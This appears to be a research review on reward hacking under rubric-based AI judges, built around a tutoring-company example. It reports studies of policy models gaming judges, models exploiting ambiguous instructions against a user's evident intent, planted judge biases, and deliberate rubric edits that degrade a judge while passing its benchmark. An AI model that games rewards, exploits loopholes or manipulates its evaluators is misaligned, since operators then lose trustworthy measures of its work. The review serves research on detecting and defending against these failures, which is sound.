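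Experience at the US Supreme Court gives the sceptics more support. Eskridge estimates that as many as 12 to 15 of Scalia and Garner's canons may be relevant to a difficult case, with some supporting each side. Krishnakumar's *Dueling Canons* (2016) studied how majority and dissenting opinions used the same interpretive tools to reach opposite results. The tools textualists favour were at least as open to this use as the purposivist tools they criticise, and the canons did not seem to lead justices to vote against their ideology. A shared theory may not solve the problem either. Krishnakumar's *Textualism in Practice* (2024) suggests that textualism's own commitments may conflict, for example stability with predictability and fair notice.

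An operator can give a judge model a single canon and forbid the others, which no one can do with Supreme Court justices. This keeps the model from choosing a canon to fit a preferred result, but the operator now chooses the canon. Kolt and colleagues list the method of interpretation, such as textualism or purposivism, among the design decisions for an AI system that follows the law.

Each choice helps some parties more than others. Narrow reading helps teachers who draft carefully, because it makes scores easier to predict from the text. Purposive reading protects the company from teachers who follow the wording of its ban but defeat its purpose, though the judge then has to work out what that purpose is. Letting specific criteria override general ones favours teachers, because they tend to write about particular lessons. If the company doesn't choose, the judge's default applies, which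 was mostly broad reading for the five models in He and colleagues' experiment.

People who write a rule may not know which canons will be used to interpret it. Eskridge cites evidence that congressional drafters are unaware of most of Scalia and Garner's canons, and argues that courts that rely on these canons could work against democracy by imposing their own values. Teachers are even less likely to guess how a judge model will read their criteria. The company could state its canon beside the box where teachers type their criteria, with an example of a reply that passes and one that fails.

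### Settling meaning case by case

Like canons, examples can help fix what a criterion means. Caputo (2024), in *Rules, Cases, and Reasoning*, draws on legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart's example of a rule banning vehicles from a park. The rule plainly covers cars, which belong to the settled core of the word "vehicle". Bicycles and pushchairs fall in what Hart called the penumbra, where the meaning is open to dispute. More definitions wouldn't end the disputes, because they would have doubtful cases of their own. A court decides one doubtful case, and the decision becomes a precedent that guides the next. As precedents accumulate, people can better predict how a new case will be decided from its similarity to old ones.

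Caputo adds an idea from Cass Sunstein, that people can agree on a decision without agreeing on the reasons. One teacher might object to Reply C because it reveals the method, and another because it leaves only a trivial sum. Both can agree that Reply C should fail, even if they never settle on a general definition of "giving the answer".

Caputo suggests using this when members of the public help choose principles for an AI system. A language model would generate examples of how each principle might apply, and people would mark the ones that matched their understanding of it. The results could also reveal people who had chosen different principles but wanted the same decisions. The tutoring company could similarly fill its file of decided cases by having teachers rule on generated replies.

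Caputo hasn't tested the proposal and acknowledges several difficulties. A model asked for examples may mostly produce typical ones, but the company most needs rulings on doubtful replies such as Reply C. Someone also has to decide which rulings count as precedents and how much weight each has. If people disagree about the underlying values, more examples may not resolve the dispute.

Precedents need interpretation too. Llewellyn counted 26 ways of handling earlier cases in one day's opinions from a single state court, and considered all of them legitimate. A court can, for instance, confine a precedent to its particular facts or extend the reason behind it to new ones. In *Dueling Canons*, Krishnakumar found that opposing justices disagreed over precedent at higher rates than over most canons.

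Suppose the company has ruled that Reply C fails, and a new reply tells the pupil to subtract 5 and then "share 15 equally among 3". A judge could decide that the ruling applies, because this reply also leaves the pupil only a division to do, or that it doesn't, because the reply never says that the result is x. The company can settle this by ruling on the new reply too. US federal courts can't decide hypothetical disputes, but the company can generate as many doubtful replies as it likes and rule on them before training starts.

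## How are loopholes in the criteria exploited?

The company can decide in advance how to judge only the replies that somebody thinks to generate. The policy model generates many thousands more during training, which reinforces whichever ones score well, including those that meet the criteria without helping the pupil. The model thus finds gaps in the criteria by trial and error. Raising the score without achieving what the operator wanted it to measure is called reward hacking.

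A person can find the same gap by reading. A teacher who dislikes the company's ban on giving answers might write a criterion that follows the ban's wording but rewards replies that defeat its purpose. Such a criterion is a loophole-seeking specification. It calls for a different defence, because the judge is applying the rubric correctly when it rewards those replies.

### Credit for things the reply never said

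*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* separates the judge's mistakes from faults in the rubric. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on medical and science questions, each with its own rubric. GPT-4o-mini, a weak judge, supplied the reward in some runs, and the stronger GPT-OSS-120B supplied it in others. Three leading models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) then checked the responses against the same rubrics. Every 25 steps, the researchers took the criteria that the training judge had newly begun to credit and calculated

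$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\text{weight of new credits that all three checkers reject}}{\text{weight of all new credits}}$$

With the weak judge, the rate rose during training from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. On HealthBench, the medical model trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The weak judge's own scores kept rising, so the decline could not be detected from them.

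The judges wrongly gave credit in three ways, in roughly equal numbers. They passed a response that met only part of a criterion, inferred a point that the response never made, or accepted something that was only on roughly the right topic. The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but in nearly the same proportions. A better judge therefore seems to make fewer mistakes, but of the same kinds.

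*MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) tested whether credit depends on the content a criterion requires. GPT-5.5 edited 1,000 responses that had earned credit during training, deleting the required content and leaving only generic statements. Two judges, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.4-mini, still gave credit in 82.0% and 69.8% of cases. When GPT-5.5 instead deleted the generic statements and kept the required content, the two judges gave credit in 93.1% and 95.0% of cases, increases of only 11 and 25 percentage points.

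Some loopholes come from loose wording. A response can get credit for "considers the patient's location" by remarking that guidelines vary by region, but that remark is less likely to satisfy "asks for the patient's location". Fan and Yoon's method rewrites such criteria between stages of training. It also scores whether the response satisfies each criterion, contains the required content and has evidence to support it, then limits the credit for that criterion to the lowest of the three scores. Accuracy on PubMedQA, a test of medical questions, was 6 to 20 points higher after training with this method than with a fixed judge. However, the method also rewards responses from which another model can recover the relevant facts, so better criteria may account for only part of the gain.

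### When the judge is right and the answer is worse

A model can exploit what a rubric leaves out even when the judge applies the rubric accurately. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, the three checkers also compared the medical model before and after training with the strong judge. They preferred the trained version on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but the original on 78.4% when they didn't. On a seven-point scale, training improved completeness by 1.07 points but reduced factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

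The researchers blame what the rubrics omitted. About 90% of the weight went to including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% to being correct or avoiding a fault. Listing what an answer should contain is easier than listing all the ways it could go wrong. But the researchers didn't train a model on a rebalanced rubric, so their evidence is only correlational.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tests another explanation, that the loopholes come from adding up the criteria. In a weighted sum, a response can miss the most important item and make up the points on easier ones. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics and scored it on HealthBench in two ways. Coverage is the score on detailed, case-specific criteria like those rewarded in training. Appropriateness is the score on criteria that physicians had agreed on and the researchers kept out of training,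 such as whether the response clearly states an emergency referral.

Coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Given only the message "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which prohibited burying the referral in a long text.

The incentive to exploit the criteria was visible before training, when the researchers edited the model's answers to 300 medical cases and recorded how the reward changed. Naming a specific item without analysing it added 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice subtracted 0.9, about as much as a harmless paraphrase could change the score. A policy model could therefore omit that advice and still earn a higher reward by naming a few extra items.

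The results did not support several other explanations. When the researchers halved the maximum length, answers became 42% shorter but appropriateness reached only 27.1. Changing the weights left it at 25.3. Training the model to imitate example answers, with no reward, raised it to 66.3, so the medical training material wasn't the cause. Appropriateness improved when the researchers changed how the judge's verdicts were converted into a score and kept the wording of the criteria the same. The two papers' explanations are compatible, since a summed score does the most harm when few criteria penalise anything.

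The damage also depended on the subject. Appropriateness fell by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in general dialogue, but rose by 16.0 in writing, for reasons the researchers could not determine.

### Planting a bias and waiting for training to find it

In an ordinary training run, nobody knows exactly which of a judge's biases the policy model is exploiting, or when it began. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this problem by planting the bias themselves. Their environment, CHERRL, uses the reward

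$$J_{\mathrm{biased}} = J_{\mathrm{unbiased}} + \alpha\, b$$

where $J_{\mathrm{unbiased}}$ is an ordinary judge's score, $b$ is 1 if the response has a chosen feature and 0 if not, and $\alpha$ is 0.5 in the main experiments. The four features were certain words, a certain format, phrases of blessing and explicit self-praise. The team trained Qwen3-4B with one bias at a time on HealthBench and on VerInstruct, a set of instruction-following tasks.

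Hacking appeared in six of the eight runs. The exceptions were blessings in instruction following and the special format in medicine, perhaps because the model rarely produced either and so had little chance to learn from the bonus. In the other six, the early association between the feature and response quality varied widely. The table reports it as an odds ratio, which compares how common the feature was in good and bad responses during the first 60 steps. A value above 1 means the feature was more common in good responses.

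| Task | Rewarded feature | Odds ratio | Step at which hacking began |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Blessings | 1.02 | 68 |
| Medicine | Certain words | 0.91 | 91 |
| Instructions | Certain words | 1.09 | 116 |
| Instructions | Format | 0.86 | 301 |
| Medicine | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |

The policy model generally found a bias sooner when the favored feature was already common in good responses. Wang and colleagues suggest that training reinforces such a feature along with the good responses that contain it. Six runs of one small model are thin evidence that this happens in general, but the possibility should worry the tutoring company. If good tutors often say "Great question!", a judge's bias toward the phrase would be quick to exploit and hard to notice.

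Self-praise did the most harm. The medical model trained without a planted bias scored 47.4 on HealthBench, while the one rewarded for self-praise scored 36.1, below the untrained model's 42.8. To catch such cases, the team built an AI agent that reads training logs without seeing the two parts of the reward separately. It detected the hacking in all six runs, and in five it placed the start within 16 steps of the team's own estimate. Two simpler monitors that examined each step in isolation missed three runs. But the agent only detects the problem, and the team tested it only on runs with a single planted bias.

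### Three repairs and their limits

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* proposes grouping criteria by the stages of a medical protocol, such as ruling out an emergency and deciding where to send the patient. A group earns its weight only if the response meets every criterion in it, so the reward is

$$\tilde{R} = \frac{\sum_k \tilde{w}_k \prod_{i \in I_k} q_i}{\sum_k \tilde{w}_k}$$

Here $q_i$ is 1 if the response complies with criterion $i$, $I_k$ is the set of criteria in group $k$, and $\tilde{w}_k$ is their combined weight. Each group also has a failure clause that cancels its credit if, for example, the response delays urgent care.

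In the tutoring service, the company could group "addresses the pupil's difficulty" (weight 2) with its ban on stating the answer (weight 5). A reply that states the answer then loses all 7 points instead of 5. If the teacher asks for the complete working, the teacher's criterion needs a weight above 7, instead of above 5, for that reply to beat Reply B, which shows only one step. The ban still isn't absolute, because the group scores are added together.

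Grouping raised appropriateness from 26.0 to 36.8 and coverage from 32.1 to 35.0, but appropriateness remained far below the untrained model's 54.1. All-or-nothing scoring doesn't seem essential, since partial credit for each group gave 36.3. A single score for the whole checklist gave 36.7, but it would let the judge decide how much each criterion counts, and the company may have written weights to prevent that.

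A second repair makes the rubric a moving target. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, removed a random share of the criteria at each training step and scored all the responses to a prompt on those that remained. Let $a_k$ be the number of points by which criterion $k$ puts a response ahead of the average response to the same prompt. If each criterion has a probability $f$ of being dropped, the response's total lead has

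$$\text{mean} = (1-f)\sum_k a_k, \qquad \text{variance} = f(1-f)\sum_k a_k^2$$

Suppose one response leads by 4 points on a single criterion, and another leads by 1 point on each of four. If half the criteria are dropped at random, both lead by 2 points on average, but the variance is 4 for the first and 1 for the second. A response that relies on one trick therefore gets a less steady reward. Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition for why the method works, not as a proven mechanism.

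Researchers trained models of up to 8 billion parameters with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and checked quality with the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6. Dropping about half the criteria raised the 8-billion-parameter model's average score from Claude over the later part of training. The score rose from 28.2% to 30.1% on the hard part of HealthBench and from 50.4% to 57.4% on ResearchQA, a set of research questions. On ResearchQA, quality still fell 16.4 points after its peak, compared with 21.5 points when no criteria were dropped. Dropping 60% of the criteria in the medical run did slightly worse than dropping none.

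Randomly dropping criteria works less well when some are duplicates. If three criteria state the same requirement, dropping each independently with 50% probability removes all three only 12.5% of the time. Dropping similar criteria as a group removes them together half the time, which improved the results further.

The third repair happens before training. In *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), one model writes a response that passes every criterion but has a serious defect, another confirms the defect, and a third revises the rubric so that the response fails. This repeats for up to seven rounds. The finished rubrics identified the better of two responses 77.1% of the time, compared with 74.0% for the best competing method and 70.1% for rubrics a model wrote in one attempt. Policy models trained on the repaired rubrics also did best in 13 of 15 comparisons.

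Accuracy fell to 71.7% when the attacking model only described possible defects instead of writing out the bad response. However, the method needs many model calls for each prompt, and errors made by the model that confirms defects can end up in the rubric. The method also finds only the loopholes that the attacking model identifies.

### Loopholes that nobody meant to write

Gunjal and colleagues had o3-mini and GPT-4o write 7 to 20 criteria per prompt from reference answers to medical and scientific questions, then used those criteria directly as the reward. *ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tests how easily a dishonest answer can exploit such rubrics. Its tasks ask for a conclusion that the supplied evidence can't support, so an honest answer has to say so.

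Eleven models wrote rubrics from the question and the evidence. Claude Opus 5 then read each rubric and wrote an answer meant to score as highly as possible on it, and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored both this answer and an honest one. The team counted a rubric as exploited if the answer written to score highly did at least as well as the honest one and a further check found that it broke the task's honesty requirements. Rubrics by Claude Opus 5, the best rubric writer, were exploited on 8% of 150 tasks, and those by GPT-5.4-mini, the worst, on 26%.

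One task required the exact probability that the drug ivermectin prevents certain outcomes of COVID-19. The evidence included no trials of whether it prevents infection, but a rubric written by one of the Claude Sonnet models treated this absence as a probability of zero and gave full marks on one criterion for "0.0%". The dishonest answer scored 100, while the honest one scored 36.

Telling the models to reward faithful use of the evidence helped only partly. On 45 especially hard tasks, the exploitation rate fell from 36% to 22% for Claude Opus 5, from 42% to 36% for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 67% to 49% for Claude Sonnet 5. Only the drop for Sonnet 5 was statistically significant, and it was no longer significant after correction for making three comparisons. The absolute rates are also uncertain. For one fixed set of rubrics and answers, the rate was 33%, 67% or 76% depending on which model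 checked for dishonesty.

### A loophole written on purpose

None of these rubric writers was trying to get around anyone's limits, but suppose a teacher is. The company bans stating the final answer, and the teacher adds the criterion "Show every step of the working except the last." For 3x + 5 = 20, Reply C from the discussion of canons fits the teacher's criterion perfectly: "Subtract 5 from both sides and divide by 3, so x is 15 ÷ 3."

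A literal check misses the loophole twice. When the teacher submits the criterion, the company might check whether any reply could satisfy both the criterion and the ban. Reply C does, and the words "except the last" look like a concession to the company. When the judge later scores Reply C, a literal reading of the ban passes it, as under the omitted-case canon. Both checks test whether a reply can stay within the wording of the ban, but not what a tutor trained on this criterion would leave for pupils to do.

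Reply C now scores 1.0. Reply A, which only asks what the pupil could do to remove the 5, fails the teacher's criterion and scores 0.7. Increasing the weight of the ban doesn't help. If that weight is $w$, Reply A scores

$$\frac{2 + w}{5 + w}$$

which approaches 1 as $w$ grows but never reaches it. Reply C passes every criterion, so it gets full marks under any weights, any grouping and any random selection of the criteria. The repairs that slow a policy model's search for loopholes therefore do nothing about this one. An attack-and-repair process might catch it, but only if the model that looks for defects knows why the company wrote the ban.

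The teacher's motive is hard to infer from the text, because teachers often give pupils a partly worked example to finish, and one doing so could write the same sentence. The company's rule misses cases it should cover, and the loophole exists whether or not the teacher was looking for it.

### Do language models look for loopholes too?

A model that writes criteria could also do this deliberately if it had a goal that conflicted with the operator's. The closest experiment is in *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes* (Choi, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin, 2025). In one scenario, a model had instructions to keep as many gold rings as possible but to comply with the user, who then asked for "some" rings. Giving one ring exploits the ambiguity, because someone who asks for "some rings" almost certainly wants more than one.

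Llama 3.1 70B gave away a single object in 318 of 480 trials of this kind, and Gemini 2.0 Flash also tended to give one, even when it had 10,000. When Choi and colleagues asked both models separately what the user wanted, they answered correctly every time, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the behaviour. Other models, including GPT-4o, generally gave more.

A second test used rules such as "A and B or C", whose meaning depends on how the terms are grouped. In a card game, a model could read the rule as "(A and B) or C" when that earned more points and as "A and (B or C)" when the payoffs were reversed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did this most, though far from consistently. A similar test with tax rules is harder to interpret, because many models predicted that the government would prefer them to pay less.

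The models all date from 2025 or earlier. Their goals came from the prompt, so the experiment doesn't show that models seek loopholes unprompted. It does show that some models can recognise an instruction's intended meaning and still act on a different one. If a teacher asks such a model for criteria that will get pupils through their homework quickly "without breaking the company's rules", it might produce the criterion about every step except the last. A judge could also choose a convenient reading if it had a stake in the score, which is more plausible when one model both answers and judges, as in DeepSeek-V4.

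No published experiment appears to have given a reward model criteria written to evade an operator's limits. Choi and colleagues tested models that follow instructions, and Qin and colleagues tested rubrics with accidental faults. A direct test would train one policy model on honest criteria and another on evasive criteria, both under the same ban, and measure how much of the work each resulting tutor leaves to pupils.

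### What tax law does about it

Tax authorities have long dealt with people who obey the letter of a rule to defeat its purpose. In *Gregory v. Helvering* (1935), Evelyn Gregory wanted to sell shares that belonged to a company she owned. If the company had handed her the shares, she would have owed tax on a dividend. Instead, she created a second company, had the first transfer the shares to it, then closed the second company six days after creating it and took the shares. Each step met the definition of a corporate reorganisation in the statute, which allowed such a transfer without immediate tax.

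The US Supreme Court accepted that people may reduce their taxes by any means the law permits, so her motive didn't decide the case. It ruled against her because the statute was about reorganisations, and a company that existed for six days and did no business had not reorganised anything. The case is a leading example of the doctrine of substance over form, under which a court looks at what a transaction does as well as what its documents call it.

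The company can judge the teacher's criterion in the same way, without guessing at motives, by asking whether a tutor that follows it still leaves pupils to do the thinking that the ban protects. By that test, Reply C effectively gives the answer.

Courts don't always take this approach. In *Inland Revenue Commissioners v. Duke of Westminster* (1936), the House of Lords let a duke reduce his tax by paying his staff under formal deeds instead of as wages, because the legal form of the payments was genuine. Many countries, including Canada (1988) and Britain (2013), have since passed general anti-avoidance rules, which let the authorities cancel a tax advantage if the taxpayer complied with the specific rules but abused them.

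The company could write its own version: "A reply also breaks this ban if it leaves the pupil no substantial part of the reasoning." This covers Reply C and loopholes nobody has thought of yet. But "substantial" is a standard that the judge has to interpret, so the company closes these loopholes by giving the judge more control. A teacher who sincerely wants pupils to finish worked examples can no longer tell from the text whether that is allowed.

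Screening for evasive criteria could mostly affect honest teachers. Suppose teachers submit 1,000 criteria, of which 10 are evasive, and the judge catches nine of those but also wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It then flags about 50 honest criteria, so roughly five out of six flagged criteria are honest. Some other teachers may stop writing unusual criteria to avoid being flagged.

Tax systems limit this uncertainty in several ways. Under Britain's rule, an arrangement is abusive only if it "cannot reasonably be regarded as a reasonable course of action", and the tax authority must consult an independent panel before using the rule. In *Canada Trustco Mortgage Co. v. Canada* (2005), the Supreme Court of Canada held that the taxpayer gets the benefit of the doubt if abuse is unclear. Many tax authorities will also rule on a transaction in advance.

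The tutoring company could rule on a criterion in advance with little effort. When a teacher submits one, the company can score a few hundred sample replies with it and show the teacher the highest-ranked ones. If Reply C is among them, the company can explain why it breaks the ban and help the teacher reword the criterion before any model trains on it.

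## Can rewording the criteria shift the judge unnoticed?

Scoring sample replies before approving a criterion works only if the samples include the kinds of cases the criterion affects. Suppose the tutoring company tests every change to its rubric on the same few hundred algebra questions. Someone could edit the rubric so that the judge does as well as before on algebra but ranks replies to geometry questions, or to upset pupils, differently. The edit would pass the test, and the company would approve it.

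*Rubrics as an Attack Surface* shows that rewording the criteria can shift a judge unnoticed, and that an editor can find such rewordings deliberately. The researchers call the result rubric-induced preference drift, a consistent shift in a judge's preferences on some kind of case after somebody edits its criteria. Unlike poisoning a judge's training data, causing this drift requires only permission to edit the criteria.

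### An edit that passes the test

The definition uses two sets of cases. The benchmark is the set on which the operator tests rubrics, and the target is a different kind of case that the judge will also handle. Let $A_{\mathrm{bench}}(R)$ be the share of benchmark pairs on which a judge using rubric $R$ picks the same response as a trusted reference, such as people's recorded preferences. $A_{\mathrm{target}}(R)$ is the same share for the target. Changing $R$ to $R'$ causes preference drift if

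$$A_{\mathrm{bench}}(R') \ge A_{\mathrm{bench}}(R) - \epsilon \quad \text{and} \quad A_{\mathrm{target}}(R') < A_{\mathrm{target}}(R) - \tau$$

Here $\epsilon$ is a small loss the operator would tolerate on the benchmark, and $\tau$ is how far agreement on the target must fall to count as drift.

The largest drift came from a rubric for choosing the safer of two responses. An automated search edited the rubric, and the judge was Qwen3-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters. The 1,000 benchmark test pairs came from PKU-SafeRLHF, and the 1,000 target test pairs came from RMB, another preference dataset.

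| Agreement with the reference | Original rubric | Edited rubric | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | 68.6% | 70.6% | +2.0 |
| Target | 82.6% | 54.7% | −27.9 |

The edit meets the first condition even if the operator tolerates no loss. An approver who saw only the benchmark would see 20 more correct verdicts per 1,000 and reasonably call the edit an improvement, even though the judge did little better than chance on the target after the edit.

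Adding a few target cases to the benchmark might not have helped. If they made up 5% of the test, overall accuracy would still rise by about half a point (0.95 × 2.0 − 0.05 × 27.9).

### Would a careful reader have noticed?

The third of the original rubric's three criteria favoured responses that set safe boundaries and, where relevant, pointed the user to safer alternatives. Under the edited rubric, a simple refusal is the safest answer to a harmful request, and any elaboration, even explaining why the request is wrong, makes the answer less safe. Suppose a user asks how to read a partner's private messages. A reply that refuses and suggests talking to the partner could beat a bare refusal under the original rubric but lose to it under the edited one.

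In blind comparisons, with 30 evaluations per evaluator for each pair of rubrics, two language models consistently preferred the edited rubrics to the originals, and human reviewers also tended to favour them. The researchers conclude that badly written rubrics didn't cause the drift. That seems right, although one of the two models, DeepSeek-V3, had also written the edits.

However, the models were asked to pick the better-designed rubric, not to identify which replies would now lose. *When Rubrics Backfire*, a summary of the same finding, describes the edits as seemingly "criterion-preserving". This is too generous for the safety rubric, because the edit partly reversed the third criterion. Someone comparing the two versions line by line would have had a fair chance of spotting the reversal.

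An edit to a helpfulness rubric was subtler. The original told the judge to consider factors including depth, creativity and level of detail. The edited version left these three out, warned against unrequested additions, and told the judge to prefer the shorter response when two were nearly tied. Qwen3-14B's agreement with the reference rose from 72.8% to 73.2% on the benchmark but fell from 61.9% to 52.4% on real-world questions. Many editors would make this change in good faith, to stop a judge from rewarding padding.

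The edits also affected judges that the search had not used. With the edited safety rubric, target accuracy fell from 82.2% to 60.5% for Gemma-3-27B and from 73.1% to 54.3% for DeepSeek-V3, while both models improved on the benchmark. The researchers then repeated the search with Gemma-3-12B as the judge and tested the resulting rubrics on three judges and four pairs of datasets. Target accuracy fell in all 12 combinations, by 1.1 to 21.0 points. Benchmark accuracy also fell in some of them, by up to 2 points, so a strict approver would have rejected those edits. Still, an operator can't count on switching judges to remove the drift, because the new judge would be given the same edited rubric.

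### From labels to trained models

To see whether drift reaches a policy model, the researchers had Qwen3-14B label 20,000 pairs of responses from each dataset, once with the original rubric and once with the edited one. They trained models on each set of labels using direct preference optimisation, a method that makes preferred responses more likely without a separate reward model. DeepSeek-V3 compared the resulting models' answers. For 8-billion-parameter policy models, the table shows how often it preferred the model trained with the edited rubric. Equally good models would each win 50% of the time.

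| Training pairs | Test prompts | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | Benchmark | 43.1% | 33.7% |
| Target | Target | 40.2% | 41.7% |
| Both | Benchmark | 39.7% | 23.9% |
| Both | Target | 43.0% | 34.1% |

The models trained with the edited rubrics lost in every setting. The result in the first row is the most surprising because the models there never trained on a target case and the judge's benchmark accuracy had not fallen. For harmlessness, it had risen from 67.4% to 69.1%.

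Accuracy counts a judge's errors without recording which cases they fall on. If two versions of a rubric have accuracies $a$ and $a'$ on the same pairs, the share of pairs $d$ on which they pick different winners can be anything in the range

$$|a - a'| \;\le\; d \;\le\; (1-a) + (1-a')$$

as long as the upper limit is below 1. For the harmlessness rubrics, that is from 1.7% to 63.5%. At the upper end, the new version would correct every old error and make almost as many new ones. Scattered errors tend to cancel out in training, but errors that all favour the same kind of reply teach the policy model to produce it. In the researchers' examples, one trained model gave one-word answers where a brief explanation would have helped, and another refused harmless requests.

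DeepSeek-V3 both wrote the edits and judged the models, but two separate reward models also put the win rates at around 40% on target prompts. The policy models were small, with 2 to 8 billion parameters. For harmlessness, the researchers used versions without the safety training a commercial model would have. The judge also had to pick one of two responses and could not call a tie. A rubric with separate weighted scores, like the tutoring company's, might drift more or less than this, and so might a policy model that keeps searching for higher scores during reinforcement learning.

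### What the usual safeguards recovered

The researchers tried three safeguards on Qwen3-14B. They showed the judge a few examples with correct verdicts, took a majority vote among three judges, or required the edited rubric to pass a second benchmark. The table gives the remaining loss of target accuracy in percentage points.

| Target cases | No safeguard | Examples | Voting | Second benchmark |
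|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness: real-world questions | 9.5 | 9.0 | 5.8 | 4.3 |
| Helpfulness: creative writing | 4.6 | 5.1 | 4.1 | 2.5 |
| Harmlessness: RMB | 27.9 | 25.3 | 25.7 | 27.9 |
| Harmlessness: PKU-SafeRLHF | 7.1 | 7.1 | 7.0 | 4.8 |

Examples barely helped, and voting helped much only on real-world questions, presumably because all three judges used the same edited rubric. The second benchmark recovered the most in three of the four settings but nothing in the worst one. In that setting, the edited rubric raised accuracy on the second benchmark from 86.9% to 89.2%, so it passed both tests and the full 27.9-point loss remained. An extra benchmark helps only if it includes cases like those where the judge has drifted.

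### How much drift happens by accident?

These losses show what a determined editor can do with sample target cases. The search could use 1,000 target pairs to revise rubrics and another 1,000 to choose among the revised rubrics. An outsider who had to guess where a judge would be used might achieve much less.

*Rubrics as an Attack Surface* also reports drift from other ways of revising a rubric, and suggests that drift can arise unintentionally. Most of those comparisons can't support that conclusion. The Few-Shot method revised the rubric using the same target cases as the main search, with the correct answers reversed. TextGrad also used target cases, but the description doesn't make clear whether their labels were reversed. Random Search drafted rubrics without feedback, but the researchers then took the drafts that passed the benchmark and chose the one that agreed least with the reference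 on the target.

The only real control is Overfit, which improved the rubric on the benchmark without using target data. With Qwen3-14B, target accuracy changed by −1.5 points on real-world questions, −0.9 on creative writing, +2.4 on RMB and −4.7 on PKU-SafeRLHF. Accidental drift seems possible, but in this small sample it was much weaker than deliberate drift, and on RMB accuracy rose.

Random Search lowered target accuracy by 2.1 to 4.7 points by choosing among at most 30 drafts, none of them written to cause harm. An employee of the tutoring company who asks a language model for 30 clearer versions of the rubric and submits a favourite can therefore shift the judge without writing any of the text.

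### Innocent changes of wording

Wording can also change verdicts when nobody chose it for that purpose. For *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) wrote 12 prompts for one judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, all with the same definition of harm. The judge used them to assess six models' answers to 400 requests from HarmBench, a safety benchmark. It classed 13.3% of DeepSeek V3's answers as harmful under one prompt and 37.5% under another.

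Some prompts differed in method as well as wording. For example, half included an instruction to check each claim in an answer separately. But even prompts that shared a method produced rates up to 20.1 points apart. The variation also depended on the subject. Across all six models, the rate for copyright requests varied by 39.6 points, while the judge labeled no answers about harassment as harmful under any prompt. Zhang had no correct labels to show which prompt was best, and did not measure how often the judge's verdict would change if the same prompt were run twice.

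Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, measured that inconsistency and subtracted it from the effect of rewording. Their judges read records of AI agents' actions and decided whether each agent had followed a written safety policy. A language model rewrote the policy, and three people checked that each rewrite kept the same obligations, scope, exceptions and thresholds. The table shows the percentage of verdicts that changed when a judge saw the same prompt again, followed by the additional percentage that changed after a rewrite.

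| Judge | Identical prompt | Added by all equivalent rewrites | Added by moving exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.8 | 1.1 | 2.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7 | 3.6 | 6.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.0 | 3.5 | 9.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1 | 7.6 | 6.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3 | −0.8 | −0.8 |

Moving the exceptions to a section at the front of the policy had the largest effect on three of the four smaller judges. For the fourth, Gemini 3 Flash, restructuring sentences had the largest effect, adding 10.4 points. GPT-5.6 Sol, the only leading model in the test, changed its verdicts no more often after a rewrite than on a repeat of the same prompt. Weng and colleagues still rate it as fragile because 31% of its changed verdicts came from clear cases with equivalent policies, but ordinary inconsistency could explain those changes.

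The paper's own figures contradict its further conclusion that judges react to meaningful and meaningless edits with "comparable strength". Replacing a strict policy with a lenient one changed 32% to 71% of verdicts, almost all from unsafe to safe, so the judges were clearly responding to the policy's content. Meaningless edits have a smaller effect, but it is still a problem for an operator using a small judge, because tidying up a rubric can change several verdicts in every hundred.

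Different judges also changed their verdicts on different cases, with less than 20% overlap between any two. Voting may therefore work better against accidental effects of wording than against deliberate drift, which carried over from one judge to another. Weng and colleagues did not test this. *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (2026) describes another remedy, which converts the rubric into a fixed scoring specification and then adjusts the distribution of scores. This made scores less sensitive to reordered or paraphrased criteria, but it would not stop an edit like the one to the safety rubric, because the specification would include the reversed criterion.

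Judges can also fail to respond to a change the operator wants. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) gave judges altered definitions of safety and changed the correct labels to match. Most judges' accuracy dropped sharply because they didn't adapt to the new definitions. An approver therefore has to check both that an edit has its intended effect and that it has no other effects.

### What an approval process has to test

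*PReMISE* (Roy, Pujari and colleagues, 2026) treats a judge with a new rubric as a new measuring instrument, even if the underlying model is the same. Its method accepts an edited criterion only if the edit makes the judge harder to fool on development cases and doesn't reduce agreement among judges by more than a fixed amount. Responses written to exploit the criteria originally got high scores 46.4% of the time, and the edits reduced this to 36.0% with almost no loss of agreement. Roy and colleagues also found that judges can agree closely even when their rubric is easy to exploit.

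The development cases came from the same datasets as the rest of the study, so this rule could miss drift on other data. The edited safety rubric passed on 1,000 benchmark pairs that the search had never used. Since new examples of a familiar kind didn't reveal the problem, the company also needs other kinds of case. If it normally tests algebra, it should add geometry, essay feedback and messages from distressed pupils. It should report results for each kind separately, since an average can hide a large loss on a rare one. Someone other than the rubric's editor should choose these cases and keep them from the editor, who could otherwise search for an edit that passes them too.

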